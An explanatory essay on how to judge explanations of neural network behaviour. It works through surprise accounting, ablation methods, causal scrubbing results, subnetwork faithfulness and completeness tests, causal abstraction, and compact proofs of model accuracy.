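# How to evaluate a proposed explanation of why a given model behaves as it does

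## What it means to explain the behaviour of a given model

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the program does some task well. The weights are then fixed, and anyone who has them can run the network, count how often it gets the task right and read every intermediate number. An explanation of the network's behaviour is an account of why these particular weights produce those results. Most people who write such explanations work in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. They do not agree on when an explanation is right or complete.

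A model can remain unexplained even when its weights are available and its accuracy has been measured. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, all open to inspection, yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how it works. They could not say how it tells cats from dogs except by pointing to the weights. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raises the same puzzle from neuroscience. For an artificial network, scientists have every connection, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole history of training examples, but what it would mean to understand the network is still an open question.

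Larger models have not made behaviour easier to explain. *Returning to ARC*, a statement by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a current example. The language model GPT-5.6 solves a high share of mathematics problems generated from a simple distribution, but nobody can derive that share by analysing how the model works.

What a model computes, how training produced it, and why its weights produce its behaviour are separate questions. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On almost every input, such a model outputs the largest number. Its training code, data and random seed account for how it came about. Lillicrap and Kording think this historical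 understanding is the best available for now, since the learning rules fit on a few pages while the weights may not compress into anything a person could follow. But as Gross and colleagues note, networks with similar training and similar performance can end up with significantly different weights. A proposed explanation therefore has to show why these particular weights, whatever their history, produce the largest number. The history may still help in finding that explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* envisages an algorithm that runs alongside training and builds the explanation as the weights develop.

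### Networks, gates and bits

A network passes numbers through a series of layers made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron's output on a given input to the network is called its activation, and it changes with the input even though the weights stay the same. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weights at every step.

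Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons, which is to say neurons that sit between input and output. Their activations are

h₁ = ReLU(x − y) and h₂ = ReLU(y − x),

and the output is h₁ − h₂. On x = 5 and y = 3 the activations are 2 and 0, and the output is 2. Swap the inputs and the output is −2. If a positive output means "x is larger", this network never errs.

A behaviour is a measurable fact about a fixed model over a stated set or distribution of inputs, such as its expected loss or its accuracy. An input distribution specifies which inputs can occur and how probable each one is. For example, every sequence of four numbers might be equally likely, or each number might be drawn independently from a bell curve. A loss function scores a single output, with lower scores for better outputs. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025)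 gives the example of the squared distance between the network's output and the right answer. The expected loss is the average score over the whole distribution, and accuracy is the probability of a right answer.

The same questions arise in a simpler setting with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that carry only TRUE and FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE when at least one input is TRUE, and a NOT gate flips its single input.

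Bits of surprise measure what an explanation achieves. An event that you gave probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise when it happens. Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2, so it carries 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE on three of the four equally likely input pairs, so TRUE has probability 3/4 and carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses this figure in its worked example. An event with probability 1 carries no surprise, and the surprises of independent events add up.

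An explanation lowers surprise by raising the probability we should have assigned to what happened. Suppose someone points out that the two inputs of the OR gate are a value and its negation. One input must then be TRUE, so the gate always outputs TRUE, and the surprise falls from 0.415 bits to zero. ARC's scoring method, surprise accounting, is based on this idea, but it also counts the surprise of whatever had to be found in the model to produce the explanation.

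### Three routes to a belief about behaviour

The most direct way to learn how a model behaves is to check every input. For the four-number task, that means running 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, which Gross and colleagues estimate takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per model. This gives each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across their 151 trained models. They chose four numbers because that was the longest sequence for which checking every input was feasible. A fifth number would multiply the count of sequences by 64, and inputs that are real numbers can't all be listed.

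The work involved is only part of the problem, as an example from the philosophy of mathematics shows. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, takes the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator keypad and forms six-digit numbers by reading a row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards, as in 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are divisible by 37. Doing the sixteen divisions takes a minute and confirms this, but doesn't show why it holds. The three digits in each line are evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then 111111a + 12210d, which equals 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. This single feature of the keypad accounts for all sixteen cases, so the result no longer looks like a coincidence.

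Mathematicians feel the same lack in major results. D'Alessandro's *Explanation in Mathematics* discusses the four-colour theorem, whose known proofs rely on a computer to check a very large number of cases (1,476 sub-cases, on one count), and quotes the graph theorist Paul Seymour, who still wants the "real" reason. Outside mathematics, too, "gold does, silver does, copper does" is a poor answer to someone who asks why metals conduct electricity. Lange mentions a mathematician, Gale, who denied that some proofs explain and others merely prove, though he later changed his mind. For those who accept the distinction, it applies to networks almost unchanged, because a fixed network's accuracy over a stated set of inputs is itself a mathematical fact, which a complete table of inputs and outputs proves without explaining.

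The standard method in machine learning is sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and using the average result as the estimate. It requires no knowledge of the model's internals and has statistical guarantees about the likely error. Wu concedes that such evidence is often more convincing than an argument from structure. But n random inputs give almost no information about behaviours much rarer than one in n. The network that compares x and y would get a thousand random pairs right, but a network that fails on one pair in a million would almost certainly get them all right too. Sampling also has the same defect as the complete table. In ARC's account, a sampler that sees a consistent result infers that there is some reason for it but learns nothing about what the reason is.

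The remaining route is to deduce the behaviour from the model's structure. In the comparing network, if x is larger than y, then h₁ = x − y and h₂ = 0, so the output is positive. If y is larger, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = y − x, so the output is negative. If they are equal, the output is zero. This deduction covers every pair of real numbers, including those nobody will ever test. It also shows what the result depends on, so someone who changes a weight can work out which pairs the network will get wrong.

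Deduction can also help estimate probabilities that are too small to measure by sampling alone. ARC imagines a detector that raises a flag only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the system shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a flag is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling flags directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

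Deductions about networks can still be wrong, because few are proofs and most rest on assumptions such as independence. Wu gives an example in which assuming independence leads to a badly wrong answer. A finished Sudoku grid has to satisfy 27 constraints, one for each row, column and three-by-three block. If we treat these constraints as independent and multiply their probabilities, the expected number of valid grids is about 0.00003. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. The estimate is derived from the rules of the puzzle, but it doesn't account for the cells that rows, columns and blocks share.

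Deduction has a mixed record on neural networks so far. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of layers) with random weights. Its method tracks how each layer transforms the input distribution, and estimates the expected loss more efficiently than sampling does. But training puts structure into the weights that such a method may miss. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of tiny trained models, each with at most 1,408 parameters. For most of the larger ones, ARC would consider merely matching sampling a major breakthrough. Deduction is therefore not always the convenient route, and the case for it is that the other two routes do not explain why a model behaves as it does, even when they give the right number.

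### Correct and complete

A proposed explanation must therefore be both correct and complete. It is correct if its statements are true of this model and lead to the behaviour being explained. It is complete if nothing about the behaviour still surprises someone who has understood the explanation.

The comparing network shows why a correct explanation must be both true and complete. One false explanation is that one hidden neuron holds x, the other holds y, and the output is the difference. It predicts every output exactly, but the activation of the neuron that supposedly holds x changes when y changes. A second explanation, that the output rises with x and falls with y, is true but incomplete. It would fit a network that computed 3x − y equally well, and that network would rate 1 as larger than 2, so the explanation doesn't show why the comparing network is always right.

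ARC observes that if a model has to choose among ten options, one can estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at any of its weights. This is a reasonable default, but it leaves the accuracy of a model that scores 95% entirely unexplained.

Each demand on an explanation can be made precise in several ways, and these do not always favour the same explanation. On correctness, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explanatory faithfulness, their term for how well an explanation fits a given model, is well defined. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether the field's usual criteria guarantee a single explanation for a fixed behaviour. One could require only that an explanation predict what the model will do, or only that it let a researcher manipulate the model, or one could require it to pass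 several tests together. Researchers who turn explanations into proofs want a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy, whereas ARC accepts an estimate with no guarantee if it is close.

People disagree about completeness in a similar way. A proof can be incomplete because its bound is well below the model's true accuracy, and an estimate can be incomplete because it leaves many bits of surprise. ARC's standard compares the total surprise with how much selection went into finding the model, because picking a model from a vast number of candidates is enough to account for some of its features. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) starts from scientific practice instead. It treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a good explanation as one that compresses observations by exploiting regularities in them.

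The question of whether a person must be able to follow the explanation underlies several of these disputes. Lillicrap and Kording regard compactness as necessary for meaningful understanding. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go, and they expect networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress. ARC does not require explanations to be understandable to people. Its explanations may be as large and unreadable as the network, since an algorithm, rather than a person, has to turn them into an estimate. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* therefore treats finding any explanation as a significantly lower bar than finding one that people can comprehend. But if nobody reads the explanation, nobody can judge it by the insight it gives them, so the tests for correctness and completeness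 have to work by calculation.

ARC has used "heuristic argument", "heuristic explanation" and "mechanistic estimate" for what it describes as essentially one idea, though the last term fits the resulting number more naturally than the process that produces it. Wu reserves "estimate" for the number and "explanation" for an argument that accounts for a value which would otherwise look surprising. It is convenient to keep that distinction, so here a heuristic explanation is the argument from a model's structure to a best guess about its behaviour, made without assuming further structure until someone points some out. A mechanistic estimate is the number that the argument yields. "Circuit" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a network of gates or, among interpretability researchers, the part of a neural network that they hold responsible for a behaviour. "Boolean circuit" is the safer name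 for the first and "subnetwork" for the second.

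## Testing an explanation by intervening on the network

In the false account of the comparing network, h₁ holds x and h₂ holds y. We can't detect this mistake by only running the network, but we can by changing an activation. For example, we can run the network on x = 5 and y = 3 but replace h₁ with its value on x = 9 and y = 1. If h₁ held x, the network would behave as though its inputs were 9 and 3, and output 6. In fact, h₁ is 8 on the second pair and h₂ is still 0, so the network outputs 8.

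Most tests of explanations in mechanistic interpretability rely on interventions, in which researchers overwrite some of the network's activations. How much a successful test supports an explanation depends on which activations they overwrite, what they replace them with, and how they score the result.

### Removing a neuron

Suppose someone claims that h₂ doesn't matter. The usual check is to ablate it, or cancel its contribution, and see whether the behaviour persists. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Resampling ablation replaces it with its value on another, randomly chosen input.

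These checks can give different results even on a network this small. Let x and y be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and read a positive output as "x is larger" and any other output as "y is larger". Setting h₂ to zero leaves h₁ as the output, which is positive exactly when x is larger, so accuracy stays at 100%. Fixing h₂ at its mean of 1/6 makes the network wrong whenever x is larger by less than 1/6, which lowers accuracy to 84.7%. Under resampling, the network is still right whenever y is larger, because h₁ is then zero. When x is larger, the resampled h₂ is zero half the time, and the answer stays correct. The other half of the time, h₂ exceeds h₁ in half of cases, so overall accuracy is 87.5%.

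*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which keeps an activation's usual spread of values and breaks only their connection with the current input. The claim being tested is usually that the activation carries no information the behaviour needs. Zero and mean ablation instead measure how a slightly different network would perform, often in a state that never occurs in normal use. In the comparing network, zero ablation hides that the right answer relies on h₂ being zero whenever x is larger.

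### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing extends resampling from single components to whole explanations. A researcher draws the network as a graph in which each node is a calculation and each arrow carries a result from one node to another. The researcher then draws a much smaller graph, the interpretation, whose nodes compute things a person can name, such as "the first number exceeds 3", and matches each of these nodes to a node of the network. Any part of the network without a match counts as unimportant.

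The hypothesis only has to imply which inputs are interchangeable at each node, not what any activation looks like. If a node represents whether the first number exceeds 3, its activations on any two inputs whose first number exceeds 3 should be interchangeable.

For example, a network might read three numbers and answer TRUE or FALSE. Nodes A, B and C feed a node D, which feeds the output. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, B represents whether the second does, and D represents whether at least one of those two numbers does. Under this hypothesis, neither C nor the third number affects the output.

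The test works backwards from the output. It starts with a randomly drawn reference input, say (5, 6, 7), whose correct answer will be used for scoring. At least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3, so D's activation may come from any other input where that is true, say (8, 0, 4). In that input, the first number exceeds 3 and the second doesn't, so A's activation may come from any input whose first number exceeds 3, such as (4, 9, 1), and B's from any input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (7, 2, 6). C's activation can come from any input. Only the first number matters to A, so A keeps the 4 and takes its other two numbers from a random input. B likewise keeps only the 2. The network then computes D and the output from the resulting activations.

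If the hypothesis is right, the answer should be as good as the one the network gives on (5, 6, 7). Repeating the procedure for many reference inputs and averaging the loss gives the scrubbed loss, which we can compare with the network's ordinary loss. The procedure makes all the permitted swaps in the same run, so it produces a single score for the whole explanation. However, it visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, and in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

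Redwood Research reports the result as a percentage of loss recovered:

(baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − ordinary loss).

A score of 100% means the swaps did not hurt performance, and 0% means the scrubbed network did no better than the baseline. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, and it depends heavily on the baseline.

### Balanced parentheses and repeated names

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers, each with two attention heads. An attention head is a component that determines, at each position in a sequence, which other positions to take information from. On randomly generated strings, the model is 99.99% accurate and its loss is 0.0003.

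A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and the nesting depth never goes negative when the string is read from one end. The team hypothesized that two heads test whether the counts are equal and whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and that a third tests the nesting depth. This broad claim recovered 93% of the loss. The score fell to 88% when the team added an account of how the first two heads get their information, and to 84% when they instead added an account of the third head's inputs. The full hypothesis scored 72%. In its final form, the test could combine activations from up to 51 inputs in one run.

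Scores usually fall as a hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. So 93% for a vague claim is not clearly better than 72% for a detailed one. A high score also does not show where a hypothesis is wrong. The team already believed that the first two heads check for an opening parenthesis at the start, but a simpler hypothesis that left out this check still recovered 88%. That score alone would not have made it clear that anything was missing.

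The baseline in this experiment was a loss of 4.30, measured after shuffling the correct labels. The full hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 1.22, which gives it a score of (4.30 − 1.22) / 4.30, or about 72%. But roughly 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57 and score 87% on the same scale. Members of the team later conceded that they should have included this comparison. They still thought the result meaningful because the model is very confident, so each error that scrubbing introduces adds a lot to the loss. The accuracy figures give this view some support, since the scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for a program that always answers "unbalanced".

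The other test case was induction, a simple way to predict text that repeats. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If "Dursley" has appeared as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the model should predict "ley" after a second "urs". In the standard account, an attention head in an early layer records, at each token, which token came before it. A later "induction head" uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier "urs", and copies it.

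*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no other processing layers. The researchers chose a set of tokens after which induction tends to help, and measured the loss on predicting the next token. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. The standard account recovered 35% of this 0.053 difference. Its individual parts recovered more, with 90% for the claim about what the heads copy, 79% for how they identify the right place, and 51% for how they represent what to search for.

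The researchers then made the hypothesis more permissive. Letting the induction heads use the average effect of all the first-layer heads raised the score to 62%, and letting them also match on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Leaving those heads intact, along with the head that marks previous tokens, raised the score to 91%. A more specific version, in which the self-matching heads behave as though they attended only to the current token, scored 86%.

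This is good evidence that the standard account was too simple for that model. It is weaker evidence for the final version, because the researchers used the same score to refine it. The 86% also can't be compared with the 72% for parentheses, because the first scale's zero point comes from disabling two heads and the second's from shuffling the labels.

### False hypotheses that pass

Redwood Research says that causal scrubbing may fail to reject a hypothesis that is importantly false or incomplete. One reason is that features can be correlated in the test data. The test uses a feature only to sort inputs into interchangeable groups, so two features that sort the data in the same way must receive the same score. For example, if every test pair given to a network that compares x and y adds up to 10, the test cannot distinguish "x exceeds y" from "x exceeds 5", even though the claim about 5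 is false outside those pairs.

Scrubbing can also improve a network's performance. Some networks contain a rule of thumb and other components that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always works, those components only hurt performance. A hypothesis that leaves them out makes the rule look more effective than it is, and the gain in performance can hide a loss from something else the hypothesis missed.

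Independent sampling can have a similar effect by averaging away errors. In the parentheses experiment, the researchers split the input to one head into several terms and scrubbed them separately. This more specific hypothesis should have scored lower, but the score rose from 77% to 84% because drawing the terms from different strings diluted a signal that had been making the model answer "unbalanced". The researchers considered the improvement unjustified.

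An invented guessing game shows how large the error can be. A model has to guess the last binary digit of a scrambled number. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. A model that can't unscramble the number should guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which averages 0.25 points a round if both kinds are equally common.

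Suppose someone proposes that the model's output represents its guess in easy rounds and the correct digit in hard rounds. To scrub a hard round whose correct digit is 1, we replace its output with the output from any round that the hypothesis labels 1. Half of these are hard rounds, in which the model declined. The other half are easy rounds in which it guessed 1, which is the correct answer for the round being scrubbed. Hard rounds now earn 5 points on average, and the average over all rounds rises to about 2.6. The false hypothesis raises the score because it uses the correct digits to determine which inputs can be swapped.

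Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the output also depends on whether a round is hard. That would rule out swaps between easy and hard rounds, and hard rounds would again earn nothing. This remedy was unfinished because the team had no general way to combine two hypotheses that divide the network into incompatible parts. They concluded that interpretability explanations are defeasible. Unlike a proof, an explanation that looked sound can be overturned by a later argument.

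The authors' confidence later fell. Some months after publication, one wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the percentages. Another author, Buck Shlegeris, called the metric the most reasonable available by a wide margin, but said the poor scores had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and that researchers should judge their methods by performance on practical tasks instead. Someone pointed out in reply that explanations of small models that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same kind of test.

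### Faithful, complete and minimal subnetworks

Many explanations make the more modest claim that a certain subnetwork is responsible for the behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "Mary and John were at the shop, and John handed a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". On this indirect-object task, the model prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of cases.

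The proposed subnetwork has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a set of "name movers" copies the remaining name to the output. To run the subnetwork alone, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every other head, using averages from sentences with three unrelated names. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. F(C) is the average logit difference of a subnetwork C, M is the whole network, and C∖K is what is left of C after knocking out a set of heads K.

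A subnetwork C is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole network M, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Here F is the average logit difference, which is 3.56 for the whole network and 0.46 (13%) lower for the subnetwork.

Faithfulness alone is a weak requirement. A network might have two identical parts that feed an OR gate, so that either can do the whole job. Each part is perfectly faithful on its own, but an explanation that mentions only one misses half the mechanism. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy, and when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over.

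Their second criterion, completeness, is meant for such cases. C is complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of its components. That is, the subnetwork and the whole network must behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. In the OR example, if C is one of the two parts, removing all of it leaves nothing of C, but the whole network still works, so C is incomplete.

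C is minimal if every component in it contributes to the behavior. For every component v, there must be some set K of the other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. The test removes K first because removing a redundant component may have little effect until its duplicate is also removed. In the OR example, the two parts together are minimal, since removing either one has a large effect once the other is gone.

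A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check completeness on every one. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search for the worst subset found discrepancies of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Every component passed the minimality check, though some changed the logit difference by as little as 1%. A simpler subnetwork that left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer came within 0.1 of the whole network's performance. Ordinary sampling showed this subnetwork to be incomplete more easily than the larger one, but both did about equally badly under greedy search.

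Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating both names should confuse it. When an extra sentence caused both names to occur twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated only the name that already occurred twice, the rate was 0.4%. This experiment tests the role of duplication more directly than another faithfulness score would, although the researchers admit that people could have found these examples without the subnetwork.

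A list of parts can be complete in this sense even if the behaviour remains surprising. The whole network, treated as a subnetwork of itself, has a faithfulness gap of zero and responds to every knockout in the same way, so it is perfectly faithful and complete but explains nothing. Even a complete list of 26 heads would not explain why the average logit difference is 3.56 rather than 1 or 10. A second sense of completeness requires that someone who knows the explanation finds nothing about the behaviour surprising, including that number.

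### Statistical tests of six subnetworks

A faithfulness gap of 13% is hard to judge without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* by applying statistical tests to six subnetworks from earlier research. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from short programs, so the correct subnetwork was known. The other four were for induction, the indirect-object task, completing the documentation of a computer function, and a "greater-than" task in which GPT-2 small has to finish a date range with a later year.

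Their three strict tests define an ideal subnetwork. Equivalence requires that the subnetwork and the full model be equally likely to outperform each other on a random input, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Independence requires that, once the subnetwork is removed, the performance of the remaining network be statistically unrelated to the full model's. Minimality requires that every connection in the subnetwork matter more than a connection from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing.

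| Subnetwork | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled programs are a useful control because they show that a correct answer can pass the tests. The other two subnetworks that passed any test come from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object subnetwork, and about half from the greater-than subnetwork, with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads rather than connections and could choose the most favourable K for each head.

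The subnetworks did better in less strict tests that compared them with random ones. Those for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks were significantly more faithful than random subnetworks containing up to 90% of the model's connections. This suggests the explanations were partly right, even though they fell short of the ideal.

Passing a strict test is weaker evidence than it sounds. A pass on the equivalence or independence test means that the test found no discrepancy in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests would miss one. The equivalence test also considers only whether the subnetwork or the full model scores better on each input, not by how much, so a subnetwork that was far too confident on half the inputs and far too hesitant on the rest could pass. With one common method of replacing activations, knocking out all of GPT-2 small did less damage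 on two tasks than knocking out the proposed subnetwork. That result reflects the replacement data, and Shi and colleagues concluded that knockout effects alone cannot establish how good a subnetwork is.

The choice of test sentences remains a problem in more recent work. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which an automated method selected 5% of GPT-2's connections for one version of the indirect-object task, and researchers then scored that subnetwork on other versions. A subnetwork found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on a version with filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A faithfulness score therefore applies only to the set of sentences used to measure it, and there may be no single subnetwork for indirect objects.

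### Whether only one explanation can pass

A hypothesis that passes every test could still have rivals that pass too. If ten identical parts feed an OR gate instead of two, all 1,023 non-empty selections of parts are perfectly faithful subnetworks. A stricter test can settle which parts are involved. The completeness criterion removes all but the full set, because any selection that leaves out a part fails when the selected parts are knocked out.

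Determining what those parts compute is harder. A component whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high is an AND gate if high means TRUE. If low means TRUE, the same component is an OR gate, because its output is TRUE whenever at least one input is. Both readings sort the inputs into the same groups and therefore permit the same swaps, so no intervention on the component can favour one of them. An engineer would see no conflict between these two descriptions of one device, but they would give different answers to the question of whether a network "checks that both conditions hold".

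*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested whether explanations are unique, using Boolean functions and networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. It considered two methods, and neither led to a single answer. The first is to find a subnetwork and then interpret it. Several subnetworks could reproduce the same behaviour, and one subnetwork could support several interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that implement it. More than one algorithm could fit a network, and the same algorithm could fit it in different places. Larger networks offer more candidates, so there is little reason to expect their explanations to be unique.

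*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed formal theory of searching for a known algorithm inside a network. It treats the network as a detailed causal model and the algorithm as a simpler one, and defines when the simpler model accurately summarizes the detailed one. Roughly, a mapping gathers many activations into each variable of the algorithm and discards the rest. The summary is accurate if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

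The standard check is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input, as when h₁ took its value from the pair (9, 1) in the opening example. Researchers make the change in both the algorithm and the network, and count how often the two outputs agree. Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Interchange interventions can also test whether a change that should alter the output does so in the predicted way, a test that the false account of the comparing network failed. Geiger and colleagues use this one theory to describe causal scrubbing, the study of subnetworks and several other methods, and allow for summaries that are only approximately accurate.

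The theory doesn't supply the algorithm or the mapping, so researchers have to propose both. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss causal structure that is present. The opposite risk is finding structure that isn't there. A variable in an algorithm may be spread over many neurons, so the mapping has to be able to combine activations, and the basic definition doesn't limit how complicated the combination may be.

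A sufficiently complicated mapping from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables can compute those variables itself, even if the network doesn't. If a layer still contains all the information in the input, any intermediate value of any algorithm can be computed from its activations by recovering the input and running the algorithm on it. Interventions don't necessarily reveal this, because the mapping also determines which activations to write into the network when a variable changes, and it can select activations that happen to produce the required output.

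Sutter and colleagues (2025) formalized this worry in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proving that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted mapping can align any network with any algorithm. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights and obtained perfect agreement under interchange interventions on the indirect-object task. These models cannot do the task, so the agreement must come from the mapping.

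The obvious reply is to restrict the mapping, and most researchers allow only linear ones. This blocks the trick, but it assumes that networks store each feature as a direction in the space of activations. If a network stores a feature in a curved or tangled form, researchers using the restricted test will wrongly conclude that the feature is absent. Geiger and colleagues define this assumption precisely within their theory, and they also define features spread across neurons. Researchers can then state exactly which mappings a result permits, but the definitions don't establish that those mappings are the right ones.

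Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique. If it can be used to predict what the network will do and to work out what an engineer should change, it may be good enough even if others would serve as well. Shlegeris's preference for practical tasks is consistent with this view. The reply seems right for the AND and OR readings of one component, which can never lead to different predictions. It is less convincing when two explanations agree on the test data but differ elsewhere, as "x exceeds y" and "x exceeds 5" do. In that case at most one of them is correct about the network in general, and more tests on the same data will not reveal which.

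### Running the network is still part of the test

If a hypothesis passes causal scrubbing, removing all the information it treats as irrelevant has little net effect on the network's loss on the inputs tried. This rules out many explanations that fit the outputs, including the false account of the comparing network. But how much it rules out depends on how many swaps the hypothesis permitted. For example, the least informative hypothesis about the parentheses model is that its final output represents whether a string is balanced. This hypothesis permits swaps only between the outputs for strings with the same correct label, and it recovers 100% of the loss.

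The tests also measure the behaviour by running the network, rather than deriving it from the explanation. Wang and colleagues obtained the logit difference of 3.56 by running GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences, and the subnetwork's score by running what was left after ablation. The researchers who studied the parentheses model estimated each scrubbed loss from 2,000 runs. In every case the network's weights do the calculation, and the explanation determines only which activations to exchange. Someone who had the hypothesis and the weights but could not run anything could not work out from the test that the parentheses model is 99.99% accurate. Scrubbed runs also miss very rare failures, like ordinary sampling. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, require an explanation to yield a bound on accuracy that follows from the weights.

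## Explanations as proofs: length against tightness

A guarantee of this kind is a theorem about one set of weights, stating that the model's accuracy over a given input distribution is at least b. Gross and colleagues build the proof from a program and an ordinary mathematical argument. The program reads the weights and returns b. The argument, written once, shows that b is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The complete proof consists of this argument and a record of every step the program took on the model. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

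The explanation determines what the program can skip. If the explanation is that the order of the input numbers hardly matters, the program doesn't have to check every order, but it does have to work out the most harm the order could do and allow for it. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. Resampling ablation replaces an activation that the explanation ignores with a typical value, whereas pessimal ablation replaces it with the most damaging value possible. A false explanation can therefore lower the bound but can't push it above the true value, unlike the false hypothesis that raised the score in the guessing game.

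Two proofs need no explanation of the model's behaviour. The trivial proof is that accuracy can't be below 0%, which takes no work. The brute-force proof checks every input. Running half the inputs and counting the rest as errors takes half the work and proves an accuracy of about 50% if the model is nearly always right. In Filan's *40* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, lead author Jason Gross describes the straight line between these extremes as the baseline for a proof with no understanding in it. A good explanation improves on this baseline by giving a shorter proof of the same bound or a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. A proof's length includes only the work of checking it, not the work of finding it.

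### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained very simple transformers to name the largest of four numbers. Each has a single attention head and no other processing layer. The head assigns the four numbers weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of what it copies from them. This gives a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and the model outputs the highest-scoring one.

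Their explanation is that the head gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 50, 40, 30, 20, the 50 therefore gets more than 200,000 times the weight of the 40. In 50, 49, 49, 49, it gets only about 53% of the total, so the hard cases are sequences where other numbers are close to the largest. Copying is reliable except for numbers below about 7, and only about one random sequence in 10,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The position of each number has only a weak influence, as does a direct path by which the last number affects the output without passing through the head.

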